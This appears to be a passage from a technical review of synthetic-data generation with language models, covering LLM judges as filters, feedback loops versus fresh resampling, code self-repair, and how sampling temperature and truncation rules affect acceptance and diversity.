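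The same flexibility can make a judge too lenient. One of the five published Melbourne requests is for "the general sentiment among current employees" about the job market and salaries. Greenstein and colleagues present it as a correct match, although a salary benchmark is unlikely to contain employees' opinions. Even a strict pass mark doesn't prevent such errors. In *DKL* (2026), a question-and-answer pair passed only if Llama 3.1 70B scored it 10 out of 10, but the filter removed only about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as badly formed.

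Judges can also reject good items for reasons that no one wrote into a rule. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested seven judges on parameter values in function calls. Some correct values were defaults from the function's description that the user hadn't mentioned. The judges accepted these 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation. In another test, Ma and colleagues hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible, and all four judges tested tended to rate the wrong value higher.

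A judge with this tendency would penalize requests that imply a value without stating it, which is one of the more interesting ways to vary the wording. The effect may be weaker here because Ma and colleagues' language-model judges had at most 27 billion parameters and ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, while Greenstein and colleagues' judge writes out its reasoning.

A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, but a language model might not. *SynthAVE* (2026) requires a minimum level of self-consistency from its judges, because small numerical differences in the computation can change the output for an identical prompt. Verdicts can also depend on which model is the judge. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol agreed on 91 of 100 synthetic items, so switching judges would have changed nine of the decisions. Greenstein and colleagues report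 no such test. They used Amazon's Nova models both to generate and to judge, so the judge may share the generator's misunderstandings.

A text rule takes almost no computation to run, while the judge has to assess most of about 45,000 candidates, 25 for each of the 1,793 examples. Greenstein and colleagues mention judging several requests in one call to save computation. According to *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), such batching sacrifices some accuracy.

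Running the fixed checks first saves computation. The APIGen pipeline checks the format of each call, runs the function, and only then uses a language model to judge whether the result fits the request. With DeepSeek-Coder-33B as the generator, the first two checks removed 19,807 of 40,000 items, so the judge model evaluated only about half. It rejected 32% of these, although all of the calls had run successfully. With the stronger DeepSeek-V2-Chat as the generator, it rejected 6%. The two kinds of check therefore catch different errors, and a better generator makes fewer of both.

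### Models trained on the requests

Greenstein and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on their 1,793 examples. For comparison, they trained two more copies on samples of the same size from ToolACE (about 20,000 examples in full) and APIGen (about 60,000). They tested all three on 1,240 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, where a fixed rule compares each call with the expected one.

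| Type of request | New data | ToolACE | APIGen | No extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function offered, one call | 82.0% | 78.3% | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| One function, several calls | 82.0% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 48.5% |
| Choice of functions, one call | 91.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| Choice of functions, several calls | 80.0% | 55.0% | 83.5% | 34.5% |
| No suitable function | 92.9% | 95.4% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
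| All requests | 85.2% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 38.3% |

The model trained on the new data had the best overall result, 7.4 percentage points ahead of the ToolACE-trained model. It also led on APIGen requests, with 73.2% against 69.0% for the ToolACE-trained model, and on ToolACE requests, with 67.0% against 63.2% for the APIGen-trained model. The overall result is stronger evidence because it was scored by a fixed rule, while a Nova model graded the other two tests.

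It is less clear that varied wording caused the improvement. The new model got 92 more requests right than the ToolACE-trained one, and 50 of these came from the 200 requests that offered a choice of functions and needed several calls. On those 200, the ToolACE-trained model made the wrong number of calls 36% of the time, and the new model 10%. This difference could come from how each dataset presents multiple calls and have little to do with vocabulary or tone.

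Most of the advantage over APIGen came from the simplest requests. The APIGen-trained model performed very poorly with the original training settings, so Greenstein and colleagues tried several others and chose a lower learning rate. They did this to make the comparison fair, but differences in training may still explain part of the gap. Training one model on one-round requests and another on five-round requests for the same calls would isolate the effect of the extra rounds.

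The new model did worst of the three when no function was suitable. It made an unnecessary call in 17 of 240 cases, compared with 11 for the ToolACE-trained model and 6 for the APIGen-trained one. For instance, it called a function that searches for lawsuits when asked about traffic laws in Texas. The judge checks every kind of generated request except those that should trigger no function, but no experiment links this to the unnecessary calls.

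### Where the cost of variety falls

Shifting the focus of the feedback changes what the next prompt emphasises, but validity and diversity still conflict. A candidate has to pass the judge before its diversity counts, so pushing too hard for variety immediately leads to more rejected candidates. The pool limits this loss, because a valid request from the second round stays available even if everything in the third round fails.

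Filtering reduces originality more for difficult calls. Suppose 80% of the candidates pass for an easy call and 8% for a hard one, leaving about 20 valid requests for the easy call and two for the hard one. If originality varied at random among valid requests, the best of 20 would on average be more original than 95% of them, but the best of two would beat only 67%. The feedback probably widens this gap, since most of the rounds for a hard call are used to fix validity. The hardest calls may therefore get the most ordinary wording, and some get no request at all.

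Selecting for diversity may also add errors to the data. If 20 candidates pass the judge and one of them is wrong, a random choice would pick it 5% of the time. But a request that no longer matches its call is likely to look unusual, so a ranking by diversity will tend to pick it more often. The share of errors in the data could then be higher than among all the candidates that passed.

The human ratings don't rule out such an effect. Annotators rated 100 examples from each dataset for completeness and coherence, and for whether the available functions could meet the request and the values in the call matched it. The average score was 87.0% for the new data, 90.2% for ToolACE and 79.7% for APIGen. The difference from ToolACE isn't statistically significant, but with samples this small, a real deficit of seven points would also fit the ratings. Greenstein and colleagues didn't have the one-round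 requests rated, so it is unknown whether four more rounds made the requests less accurate as well as more varied.

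## Whether showing the model its rejected outputs beats sampling afresh

A larger pool of candidates may explain why Greenstein and colleagues got more varied requests from five rounds than from one. Extra tries distort any comparison between the last round of a feedback loop and the first. A generator that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, even if its prompt never changes. A feedback loop should therefore be compared with fresh sampling that uses the same number of model calls or, more strictly, the same number of tokens, because feedback text makes every prompt longer.

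### The case for each method

Feedback should help most when an item has to meet many requirements at once, because a rewrite can keep the parts that were already right, while fresh resampling discards them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, had a model answer medical questions that came with about 12 criteria each. If a generator meets each of 12 criteria 90% of the time, independently, a fresh answer meets all 12 only 28% of the time. If a draft fails two criteria, and a rewrite has a 90% chance of fixing each and still meets the other ten, the rewrite passes 81% of the time.

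This advantage shrinks, and can disappear, if the rewrite breaks any of the ten criteria that the draft met. With a 5% chance of breaking each one, the pass rate falls to 48%. With a 10% chance, it falls to 28%, the same as for a fresh answer. Li and colleagues therefore use a rewriting prompt that lists the criteria the draft already meets and tells the model to preserve them.

Feedback should also help when success is rare. A generator with a 1% chance of success per try needs 69 fresh tries for a 50% chance of at least one success. Sampling afresh leaves the chance per try at 1%, but telling the generator which fact is missing can raise it.

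The main argument for sampling afresh is the risk of fixation. A language model chooses each word based on its whole context, so showing it a rejected draft may make phrases from that draft more likely to reappear. Even a short correction could have this effect, since the feedback in Cheng and colleagues' loop contains the wrong finding as well as the right one. The review-rewriting test in *Self-Refine* offers some indirect evidence of fixation, because ChatGPT failed completely when it rewrote without comments. But it did much better with specific comments, so good feedback can outweigh the influence of the old text.

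Ten fresh tries also give ten separate drafts, while ten rewrites may only develop one, which matters if the data should be varied. Fresh tries can run at the same time, whereas a feedback loop has to wait for the checker after every draft. Their prompts are also shorter because they contain no rejected records. If each rejected record has 1,000 tokens and a feedback loop keeps them all in the prompt, the ten prompts for one order contain 45 of them in total, or 45,000 extra tokens. Keeping only the latest rejected record reduces this to 9,000.

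### A calculation from the clinical records

Cheng and colleagues report success rates for one to ten tries, which allow a partial comparison. They also tested a version without the feedback loop, which had an accuracy of 66% instead of 99%. But that version appears to stop after one try, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of nine more tries.

If every order in a group had the same chance p of success on every fresh try, the formula for several tries would reduce to 1 − (1 − p)^K, where K is the number of tries and p is the group's first-try success rate. The generators sampled their words at random, so fresh tries would have produced different records each time. The table compares this formula's results with the feedback loop's reported success rates.

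| Generator | Cases | First try | Fresh, 3 tries (at most) | Feedback, 3 tries | Fresh, 10 tries (at most) | Feedback, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Unusual | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Unusual | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B | Unusual | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Unusual | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
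| Llama-3.1-70B | Typical | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | Typical | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The figures for fresh tries are upper limits because the orders in a group differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the unusual orders have a 30% chance per try and the other half 6%. The average is still 18%, but ten fresh tries fill only 72% of the orders instead of 86%, because the easy ones pass early and the hard ones keep failing. In the extreme case, 18% of the orders always succeed and the rest never do, so ten tries fill no more orders than one try does.

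For unusual cases, both small models did better with feedback than they could have done with fresh tries. Llama-3-8B filled 58% of the orders within ten tries with feedback, while fresh tries would have filled at most 40%. Differences in difficulty between orders can't explain the gap, since they would only lower the figure for fresh tries.

With Llama-3.1-70B, the difference after ten tries is too small to be good evidence that feedback helped. Fresh tries would reach 88% if the first-try rate were just over 19% instead of 18%. The result after three tries is stronger evidence, because fresh tries would need a first-try rate of 23% to match it. After ten tries, even an ineffective method has filled most of the orders, which leaves little room for a difference.

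If every try were a fresh sample, the average success rate among the remaining orders could only fall or stay level, because the easier orders would tend to succeed first and drop out. For unusual cases with Llama-3-8B, the rate instead rose from 5% on the first try to about 7% on the second and third and 11% on the fourth and fifth, before falling to about 8%. The messages must therefore have made at least some of the hard orders easier.

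For typical cases, feedback did worse than the upper limit. Harmful feedback or differences in difficulty could explain the figures equally well. With Llama-3.1-70B, the reported success rates on typical orders after one, three and five tries were 82%, 94% and 98%. Feedback that has no effect would give these rates if 69% of the orders always pass and the other 31% have a 42% chance on each try. The rates would be the same if every order has an 82% chance on its first try and feedback cuts this to 42% on all later tries.

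An experiment could settle this by randomly splitting the orders that failed their first try into two halves, so that each had a similar mix of hard and easy orders. One half would get fresh tries and the other would get feedback, with the same number of further calls for each.

Cheng and colleagues leave the rejected record out of the prompt, so the results for the small models are evidence for naming the error but not for showing the rejected text. This also makes fixation less of a risk than in a loop that returns whole drafts. A third group could see the rejected record as well.

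By the same rough calculation, Llama-3-8B would need a limit of at least 17 fresh tries, instead of ten with feedback, to fill 58% of the unusual orders. Because both methods stop at the first pass, fresh sampling would average about 12 calls per order and feedback about seven. Feedback would then use less compute as long as its average call took less than about 1.6 times as much compute as a fresh one, which seems likely when the messages are short lists and the records can have up to 1,024 tokens. For Llama-3.1-70B, a limit of 11 fresh tries might be enough, so even a slightly longer prompt could cancel the benefit of feedback.

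### Repairing computer programs

Researchers have studied the question most directly with code, where a program can run the tests and return an error message. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson and colleagues (2023) tested CodeLlama-13b-instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short Python tasks. When a program failed, a model explained why, and then a model rewrote the program using that explanation. After accounting for the computation used for repairs, they found that independent samples did as well or better in several cases, especially when computation was limited. Artificially improving the explanations made repair much more effective, which suggests poor diagnosis was a large part of the problem.

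Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven newer models, allowing each a first attempt and up to four repairs per problem. The repair prompt contained the task, the latest failed program and its error message. Repair raised the share of problems solved by 16 to 30 percentage points on the 257 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, and by 5 to 17 points on the 164 problems from HumanEval.

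The totals could not have fallen, because a solved problem leaves the loop and stays solved. The share of the remaining problems that each repair solved is more informative, and the table shows it for four of the models on MBPP.

| Model | Solved at first | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Solved in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 25% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 72% |
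| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 58% | 23% | 4% | 8% | 91% |
| Qwen3 32B | 71% | 37% | 21% | 16% | 3% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 63% | 38% | 19% | 6% | 94% |

The first repair solved between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the failed problems, while the fourth solved less than a tenth of what remained. Part of this fall is expected, because only the hardest problems are left. Fixation may also contribute, and it can be extreme in this experiment because Arimbur set the temperature to 0, so the same prompt always gives the same output. If a repair returns the failed program unchanged, the error message is also unchanged, the next prompt is identical to the last one, and every later repair returns the same program.

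Temperature 0 makes the gain over a single attempt a poor measure of what feedback adds, because fresh tries would return the first program every time and gain nothing. Arimbur also compared repair with independent samples for the same number of tokens, and concluded that repair has a greater advantage as models improve. But independent samples only differ at a higher temperature, so that comparison changes the temperature as well as the feedback.

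Some of the repairs probably had little to do with programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, from 73% to 90%, but its first score was low partly because its reasoning text interfered with extracting the code. A second attempt could pass just by presenting the same solution more cleanly.

The models repaired about 77% of name errors, where a program uses a variable or function that it hasn't defined, but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs and gives the wrong result. The message for a name error identifies what is missing, while a failed assertion leaves the model to work out the cause. Similarly, in checks on synthetic data, "the place name is missing" nearly specifies the fix, but "too similar to an earlier item" doesn't indicate what to write instead. Feedback should therefore have a clearer advantage for missing attributes than for low diversity.

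The wording of the repair prompt had a smaller effect. With Llama 3.3 70B, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the repair added 5.5 points to the gain compared with the minimal prompt.

*Feedback Friction* (2025) tested whether a model can correct its mistakes when given nearly perfect feedback. The model attempted each problem, received feedback aimed at its mistake, and tried again. A second model wrote the feedback with access to almost complete correct answers. The first model's accuracy still levelled off below what it would have reached by using all the feedback. Most of the persistent errors came from a failure to use the feedback rather than from faults in it, and neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the data explained the failure.

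This limits what better error messages can achieve, but it doesn't show that sampling afresh would work better. A model that keeps making the same mistake after a correction may also make it in most fresh samples. The finding means a data-generation loop needs a fixed limit on attempts, even when its checker always gives the right reason for rejecting an output.

### Loops with language models as judges

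Li and colleagues used a feedback loop to build 28,683 test items, each a pair of answers to the same question. One answer had to meet every criterion, and the other had to fail a chosen few. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 judged them. For a flawed answer, the judge checked that it failed the chosen criteria and met all the others. When the judge rejected a draft, the generator received that draft, the full list of criteria, the ones it had missed and an explanation. The researchers agreed with the labels for 92 of 100 sampled pairs.

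Li and colleagues also tried fresh sampling. GPT-5 wrote 32 answers to each medical question, and the program paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. GPT-5 then picked the better answer in only 27% of pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that such pairs are too hard to tell apart, because the answers differ in length and style while the violations are subtle. But guessing would be right 50% of the time, so either GPT-5 tended to prefer the lower-scoring answer or the scoring was stricter than a simple choice between two answers.

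This test measures how easily models can distinguish two answers. To compare the methods, it would be more useful to know how often the best of 32 fresh answers met every criterion and how often the loop succeeded after the same number of calls.

In another test, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-235B find the passage relevant to one criterion and rewrite only that passage so that it broke the criterion. Untrained base models of very different sizes then identified the altered answer about 80% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to visible inconsistencies, such as sudden changes of tone and references that no longer fit. Some of the answers may have been easy to spot because the edits introduced faults instead of removing them. Still, correcting a single passage can leave similar inconsistencies in synthetic data, and a check on the corrected attribute alone won't find them.

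In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated guidelines for customer-service agents at airlines, insurers and healthcare companies. Two LLM judges checked whether the guidelines in each workflow overlapped or contradicted one another, and a model rewrote the faulty ones using the judges' reasons. The researchers ran this loop for a fixed ten rounds and kept the round with the highest pass rate, rather than defaulting to the last.

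That precaution is sensible because a later round can be worse even if the model rewrites only the faulty guidelines. A guideline that passed may conflict with the new version of another guideline, and the judges may give the same text a different verdict. In the code experiments each problem is separate, so a solved problem can't become unsolved in this way.

Choosing the best of ten rounds makes the result look better than it is. Yang and colleagues generated 30 workflows per domain, three for each of ten customer requests. If the true pass rate were 80% in every round, the measured rate for 30 workflows would typically vary by about 7 points by chance, and the highest of ten independent measurements would average about 91%. Successive rounds share much of their text, so the actual inflation is probably smaller. Judging the chosen round again would remove most of it.

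A second loop in the same project uses feedback to find guidelines that produce violations a judge can't detect. It runs for up to three rounds. In each round, a model writes several altered versions of a guideline, and an agent answers a customer under each one. The program accepts a version if one judge confirms that the agent's behaviour has changed and another judge, which sees only the original guideline, finds no violation. All the judges' comments go into the prompt for the next round.

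The acceptance rule can't distinguish a well-hidden violation from behaviour that is different but allowed. If an accepted version causes a violation, the second judge must have made a mistake. A human expert disagreed with this judge on only 16 of 100 sampled versions, which included both accepted and rejected ones. So at most 16 of the 100 can be accepted versions that cause violations. If the program accepted more than 16 of them, some of the accepted versions don't cause violations. More rounds of feedback don't fix this, because they help the generator satisfy the rule as written.

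Wrongly rejecting a good item also does more harm in a feedback loop than in fresh resampling. Both lose the item and use another call, but only the feedback loop gives the generator a false correction. In one conversation from *COMPLIBENCH*, a customer asked for documents for "this year's policy term", and the agent correctly repeated those words. GPT-5, acting as judge, marked this as a violation because the agent hadn't given exact dates. In a feedback loop, that explanation would push the generator to invent dates that the customer never mentioned.

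Yang and colleagues examined 208 errors in GPT-5's judgements of compliant turns. Of these, 25 were over-strict readings of this kind and another 25 came from faulty chains of reasoning. The most common error, with 119 cases, was matching a turn to the wrong guideline. If that judgement were used as feedback, the model could rewrite the turn to satisfy a rule that doesn't apply. Fixed rules also make mistakes, but when a program reports a missing place name, it at least gives the actual reason the text failed its test.

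### Restarting after a few rewrites

A program can combine repairing existing drafts with starting again. Arimbur describes REx, a strategy by Tang and colleagues that chooses between them after each failure using Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for how promising each option is, draws a random value from each distribution and follows the option with the highest value. Promising drafts therefore get most of the calls, but the program still tries other options occasionally.

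A simpler rule is to restart after a fixed number of failures, and the clinical figures show that the right number depends on the model. Llama-3.1-70B fills 55% of its unusual orders within three tries with feedback. If all orders were equally difficult, three separate runs of three tries would fill 91% with nine calls, compared with 88% for ten tries in a single run. Because difficulty varies, 91% is an upper limit, and restarting might be better or worse.

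The calculation is clearer for Llama-3-8B, which fills only 18% of its unusual orders within three tries. Three separate runs of three tries would therefore fill at most 45%, well below the 58% from one run of ten. Two runs of five tries would at best equal the single run. The model succeeded most often on its fourth and fifth tries, so restarting it after three failures would discard the messages just before they helped most.

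## How sampling temperature changes the acceptance rate

A restart is useless at a temperature of 0 because the next try will be the same as the last one. A higher temperature makes the output more varied but can also make it less accurate, and the acceptance rate depends on both effects.

### The formula

For each possible next token, a language model computes a score called a logit, written z. The sampling program divides every logit by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities:

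probability of token i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j ÷ T) over all tokens j)

If p_i is the token's probability at temperature 1, this is the same as

probability of token i = p_i^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all tokens j)

Suppose a tweet can continue in three ways, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at temperature 1.

| Temperature | First | Second | Third | Chance that two draws coincide |
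|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The last column is the sum of the squares of the three probabilities. The effect compounds over a whole text. If a tweet involved ten independent choices like this, about one pair of tweets in 17 would match on all ten at temperature 0.6, compared with about one in 3,100 at 1.4.

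A higher temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one sensible token has a probability of 99.9% and 10,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.1% equally. The combined share of the unsuitable tokens rises to 9% at a temperature of 1.4 and to 76% at 2, although each one remains very unlikely. The formula uses only the logits, so it raises the chance of a meaningless word as much as that of an unusual but sensible word with the same probability.

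### Earthquake tweets at five temperatures

Delos Reyes and colleagues ran their tweet generator, Gemma 3 1B, at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, with orders based on six real earthquakes. More tweets passed all the checks at higher temperatures, both in each round and overall, and 1.4 gave the most accepted tweets for every earthquake. Most of the gain came from more tweets passing the diversity check, while pass rates on the place and damage checks rose only slightly.

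The diversity check's design helps explain this. It compares a tweet's four-word sequences with those of 100 random tweets from the collection, and rejects the tweet if its Self-BLEU exceeds 40 out of 100. The largest collection ended with 58,495 tweets, so a random sample of 100 would almost never include the one tweet that a new tweet copies. The check therefore mainly detects phrases common throughout the collection, and a higher temperature makes those phrases less frequent.

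The small gains on place and damage are more surprising, because flattening the probabilities should make the ordered facts slightly less likely. The gains may occur because each order gets several tries, and a higher temperature makes those tries differ more. Acceptance per order can then rise even if acceptance per tweet stays the same.

*Exploring More to Solve More* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of effect with LLaDA-8B, a text diffusion model. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The table shows the share of programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark that LLaDA-8B solved at least once.

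| Temperature | 1 try | 2 tries | 8 tries | 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 37% | 46% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 38% | 48% | 57% |

Temperature had almost no effect on the results with a single try, but a large effect with 32 tries. At a temperature of 0.2, most of the extra tries repeated earlier failures.

The tweet experiment has two limits. First, acceptance was still rising at 1.4, so the best temperature for this system could be higher. Second, none of the three checks tests whether a tweet makes sense. In the failed San Francisco order, which came from a run at 1.4, one tweet reported massive structural damage and said in the same sentence that officials called the damage minimal. An incoherent tweet can contain the right place name, and its odd wording helps it pass the diversity check. The acceptance rate could therefore rise while tweet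 quality falls.

Delos Reyes and colleagues also tested the accepted tweets by having Gemma 3 4B predict each tweet's damage level. Its predictions matched the requested level for 29% to 57% of the synthetic tweets, depending on the earthquake, and matched the label for 32% to 65% of the real ones. The synthetic tweets had the lower match rate for four of the six earthquakes. The comparison may favour the real tweets, because their labels came from a larger Gemma model, which may label tweets similarly. All the synthetic tweets in this test were generated at a temperature of 1.4, so the test would have to be repeated on tweets generated at 0.6 to show whether temperature caused the lower match rates.

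### Why acceptance can rise and then fall

An item has to be valid, meaning that it passes the attribute checks, and it has to differ enough from the items already kept. The acceptance rate for generated items is therefore a product:

acceptance rate = share of items that are valid × share of valid items that are different enough

Raising the temperature usually increases the second factor and eventually reduces the first. This table uses invented numbers to show how the two factors combine under a strict and a loose diversity limit.

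| Temperature | Valid | Different enough, strict limit | Accepted, strict limit | Different enough, loose limit | Accepted, loose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 30% | 24% | 80% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 78% | 50% | 39% | 90% | 70% |
| 1.4 | 70% | 70% | 49% | 95% | 67% |
| 1.8 | 40% | 85% | 34% | 98% | 39% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 99% | 10% |

Under the strict limit, acceptance peaks at a temperature of 1.4. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 reduces the number of valid items by a tenth but increases the share of them that pass the diversity check by two fifths. At 1.8, only 40% of items are valid, so acceptance would be below the 49% peak even if every valid item passed the check. Under the loose limit, the diversity check rejects few items, and acceptance peaks at 1.0.

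The best temperature can also change during a run, because the diversity check rejects more items as the collection grows, just as it would with a stricter limit. A program could therefore start at a low temperature and raise it as these rejections increase.

Zhang and colleagues measured both factors of this product in a simple task, generating number sequences with a constant step, such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The factors were the share of sequences that were valid and the share of valid sequences that were unique. Higher temperatures increased uniqueness, but validity dropped sharply. The study used a diffusion model, which can fill several blanks in the same pass, before the new tokens can influence each other. The temperature at which validity drops may therefore not carry over to ordinary language models.

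### How much validity a higher temperature costs

Recent tests mostly find that performance drops little as temperature rises to 1. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four open models on 1,094 questions, and the rate of complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point. In *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), models had to reply with only a number. Qwen 2.5-3B complied every time at every temperature from 0 to 1, and Mixtral-8x7B's compliance rate fell only from 58.8% to 56.7%. On one dataset in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), however, the factual alignment score of Falcon-7B, an older model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47, while most other models' scores changed by no more than 0.02.

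Temperatures above 1 can sharply lower the acceptance rate. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that most models were incoherent at a temperature of 2. At 1.5, the open-source models no longer wrote gibberish, but over 70% of their responses were unusable, mostly because of the wrong format. A data-generation loop with a format check would have accepted less than 30% of those responses. At 1, the responses were structured and coherent.

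The tweets may have remained acceptable at a temperature of 1.4 partly because they are short. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsuitable, a 40-token tweet has a 96% chance of containing no unsuitable tokens, but a 1,000-token clinical record has only a 37% chance. A long record therefore needs a lower temperature than a tweet, or some other way to limit unlikely tokens.

Averages can also hide differences between orders. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) measures a separate success curve for each question, typically from 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Similar curves for each kind of order would show whether a temperature that suits typical cases also suits unusual ones. If it doesn't, changing the temperature changes the mix of data kept as well as the amount.

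### Rules that exclude unlikely tokens

Most sampling programs can apply a truncation rule, which excludes unlikely tokens before each draw. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of this kind on 29 open-weight models. At one point in a story by Llama-3.1-8B, top-p kept 4 tokens at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, it needed 51,845 tokens to reach 90%, so it excluded very little of the nonsense.

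Acceptance can start to fall at temperatures well below 2. With Qwen3.8-27B, every sampling rule solved 61% to 64% of a set of programming problems at temperatures up to 1. At 1.3, top-p with a 95% share solved 51%, while several other rules still solved 63%. Coding agents based on Qwen3.5-9B and using top-p resolved 46% of software issues at a temperature of 1 and none at 1.5, where they would have needed to write many commands in a row without errors.

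Another rule, top-nσ, keeps only the tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit. Dividing the logits by the temperature scales the gaps between them and their standard deviation equally, so temperature doesn't change which tokens the rule keeps. In a test that used fixed rules to grade long structured outputs such as tables, top-nσ with a limit of one standard deviation kept its score of 29% at a temperature of 1.5, while top-p fell to 13%.

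This stability is a drawback for anyone who wants varied data. In the stories that Roush and colleagues generated, top-nσ kept a median of one token per step, so the temperature could not change the next token at half of the steps or more. The benchmarks measure only quality, so they don't show how many different texts the rule would produce. Min-p, which keeps tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, may be a better compromise. Its median rose from 1 token at a temperature of 1 to 14 at 2, and the coding agents using it still resolved 48% of issues at 1.5.

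The order in which a program applies temperature and truncation also matters. The widely used programs vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face's library apply the temperature first and then truncate. Llama.cpp does the reverse by default, so its pool of tokens stays the same at every temperature. When Roush and colleagues truncated first, min-p and two other rules stopped collapsing at high temperatures. A temperature of 1.4 can therefore produce quite different text in two programs. Delos Reyes and colleagues don't report a truncation rule, so their result is hard to apply to another system.

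### Correcting labels instead of rejecting texts

A text that doesn't match the label it was generated for may still be useful under a different label. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) used GPT-3 to write training texts for eight classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They tried temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 and kept all the texts. At higher temperatures, the texts were more diverse but matched their labels less often. Even so, classifiers trained on texts generated at 1.3 were more accurate than those trained on texts from 0.3.

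For data generated at a temperature of 1.3 with an added penalty on frequently used tokens, replacing the wrong labels raised the accuracy of the trained classifiers by 14.4 percentage points. This is close to a best case, because for most tasks the new labels came from a classifier trained on real data, which someone generating data from scratch wouldn't have. Removing texts that fitted none of the labels had no consistent benefit.

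A tweet system could do the same by storing a tweet under the damage level it actually describes. This would save compute, but the original order would remain unfilled. If the generator tends to turn unusual cases into typical ones, relabelling would add extra typical cases to the data. The program would need to keep retrying the original order to preserve the mix.

### New wording and new content

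Raising the temperature can vary a text's subject as well as its wording, but only by flattening the model's existing preferences. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of cases when asked for a number from 1 to 100. If a model did this at a temperature of 1 and chose the other 99 numbers equally often, the share of 42 would fall to 40% at a temperature of 1.4 and 16% at 2. A program that draws the number at random and puts it in the prompt gives each number a 1% share without changing the temperature. This also works with models whose API has no temperature setting, such as GPT-5-mini.

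The tweet orders already specify the place and the damage, so changing the temperature mostly varies the wording and minor details. A check that counts shared word sequences detects this kind of variation well, but a check based on embedding similarity might show a smaller gain.

*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) argues that a higher temperature doesn't identify what should vary, how often, or in which combinations. Its method takes this information from real examples. A language model compares small groups of examples and lists the attributes they share and those that differ. A program counts how often the attributes occur together, draws a combination for each new item, and puts it in the prompt.

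Triaridis and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write 300 weather reports for each of ten cities. They then counted how many of the combinations of temperature, sky, wind and rain or snow that occurred there the following year appeared in the reports. With only the city's name in the prompt, the reports covered 21% of the combinations. Adding 300 example reports to the prompt raised this to 24%, while drawing from the mined attributes raised it to 68%. Drawing from the original weather categories instead raised it to 83%. Part of the gap between 68% and 83% may arise because the mining step found no separate attribute for windy days, although 24 of the 300 examples were meant to describe one.

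Varying the wrong attributes may not increase diversity and can reduce it. In another test, Triaridis and colleagues had language models simulate users asking for programming help, and measured how many clusters of real user behaviour the simulations covered. GPT-4o covered 30% of the clusters with a plain prompt, 26% when each simulated user had a different persona, and 73% with attributes mined from real conversations. Personas lowered coverage for four of the five models tested. A persona may change a user's job and background without changing how the user asks for help.

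A general request for variety can also lower quality. Triaridis and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra design 20 folding chairs as working 3D models. When they asked it to make each chair different from the last, the average quality score fell from 82 to 71. With sampled attributes, the chairs varied even more and scored 84. None of these tests included a higher temperature, so they support using sampled attributes rather than prompts alone, but don't measure how much a higher temperature could have reduced the difference.

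Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, compared their method with temperature sampling. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the same example with ten different instructions and looked at its hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer. At layer 16, the hidden states for the ten instructions were close together. Chytas and Singh reasoned that shifting the hidden state slightly could imitate a change of instruction, so one prompt would give varied results without a higher temperature.

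To test this, they generated data from 100 real examples and trained two small models on it. The two tasks were answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and sorting news into four topics (AG News).

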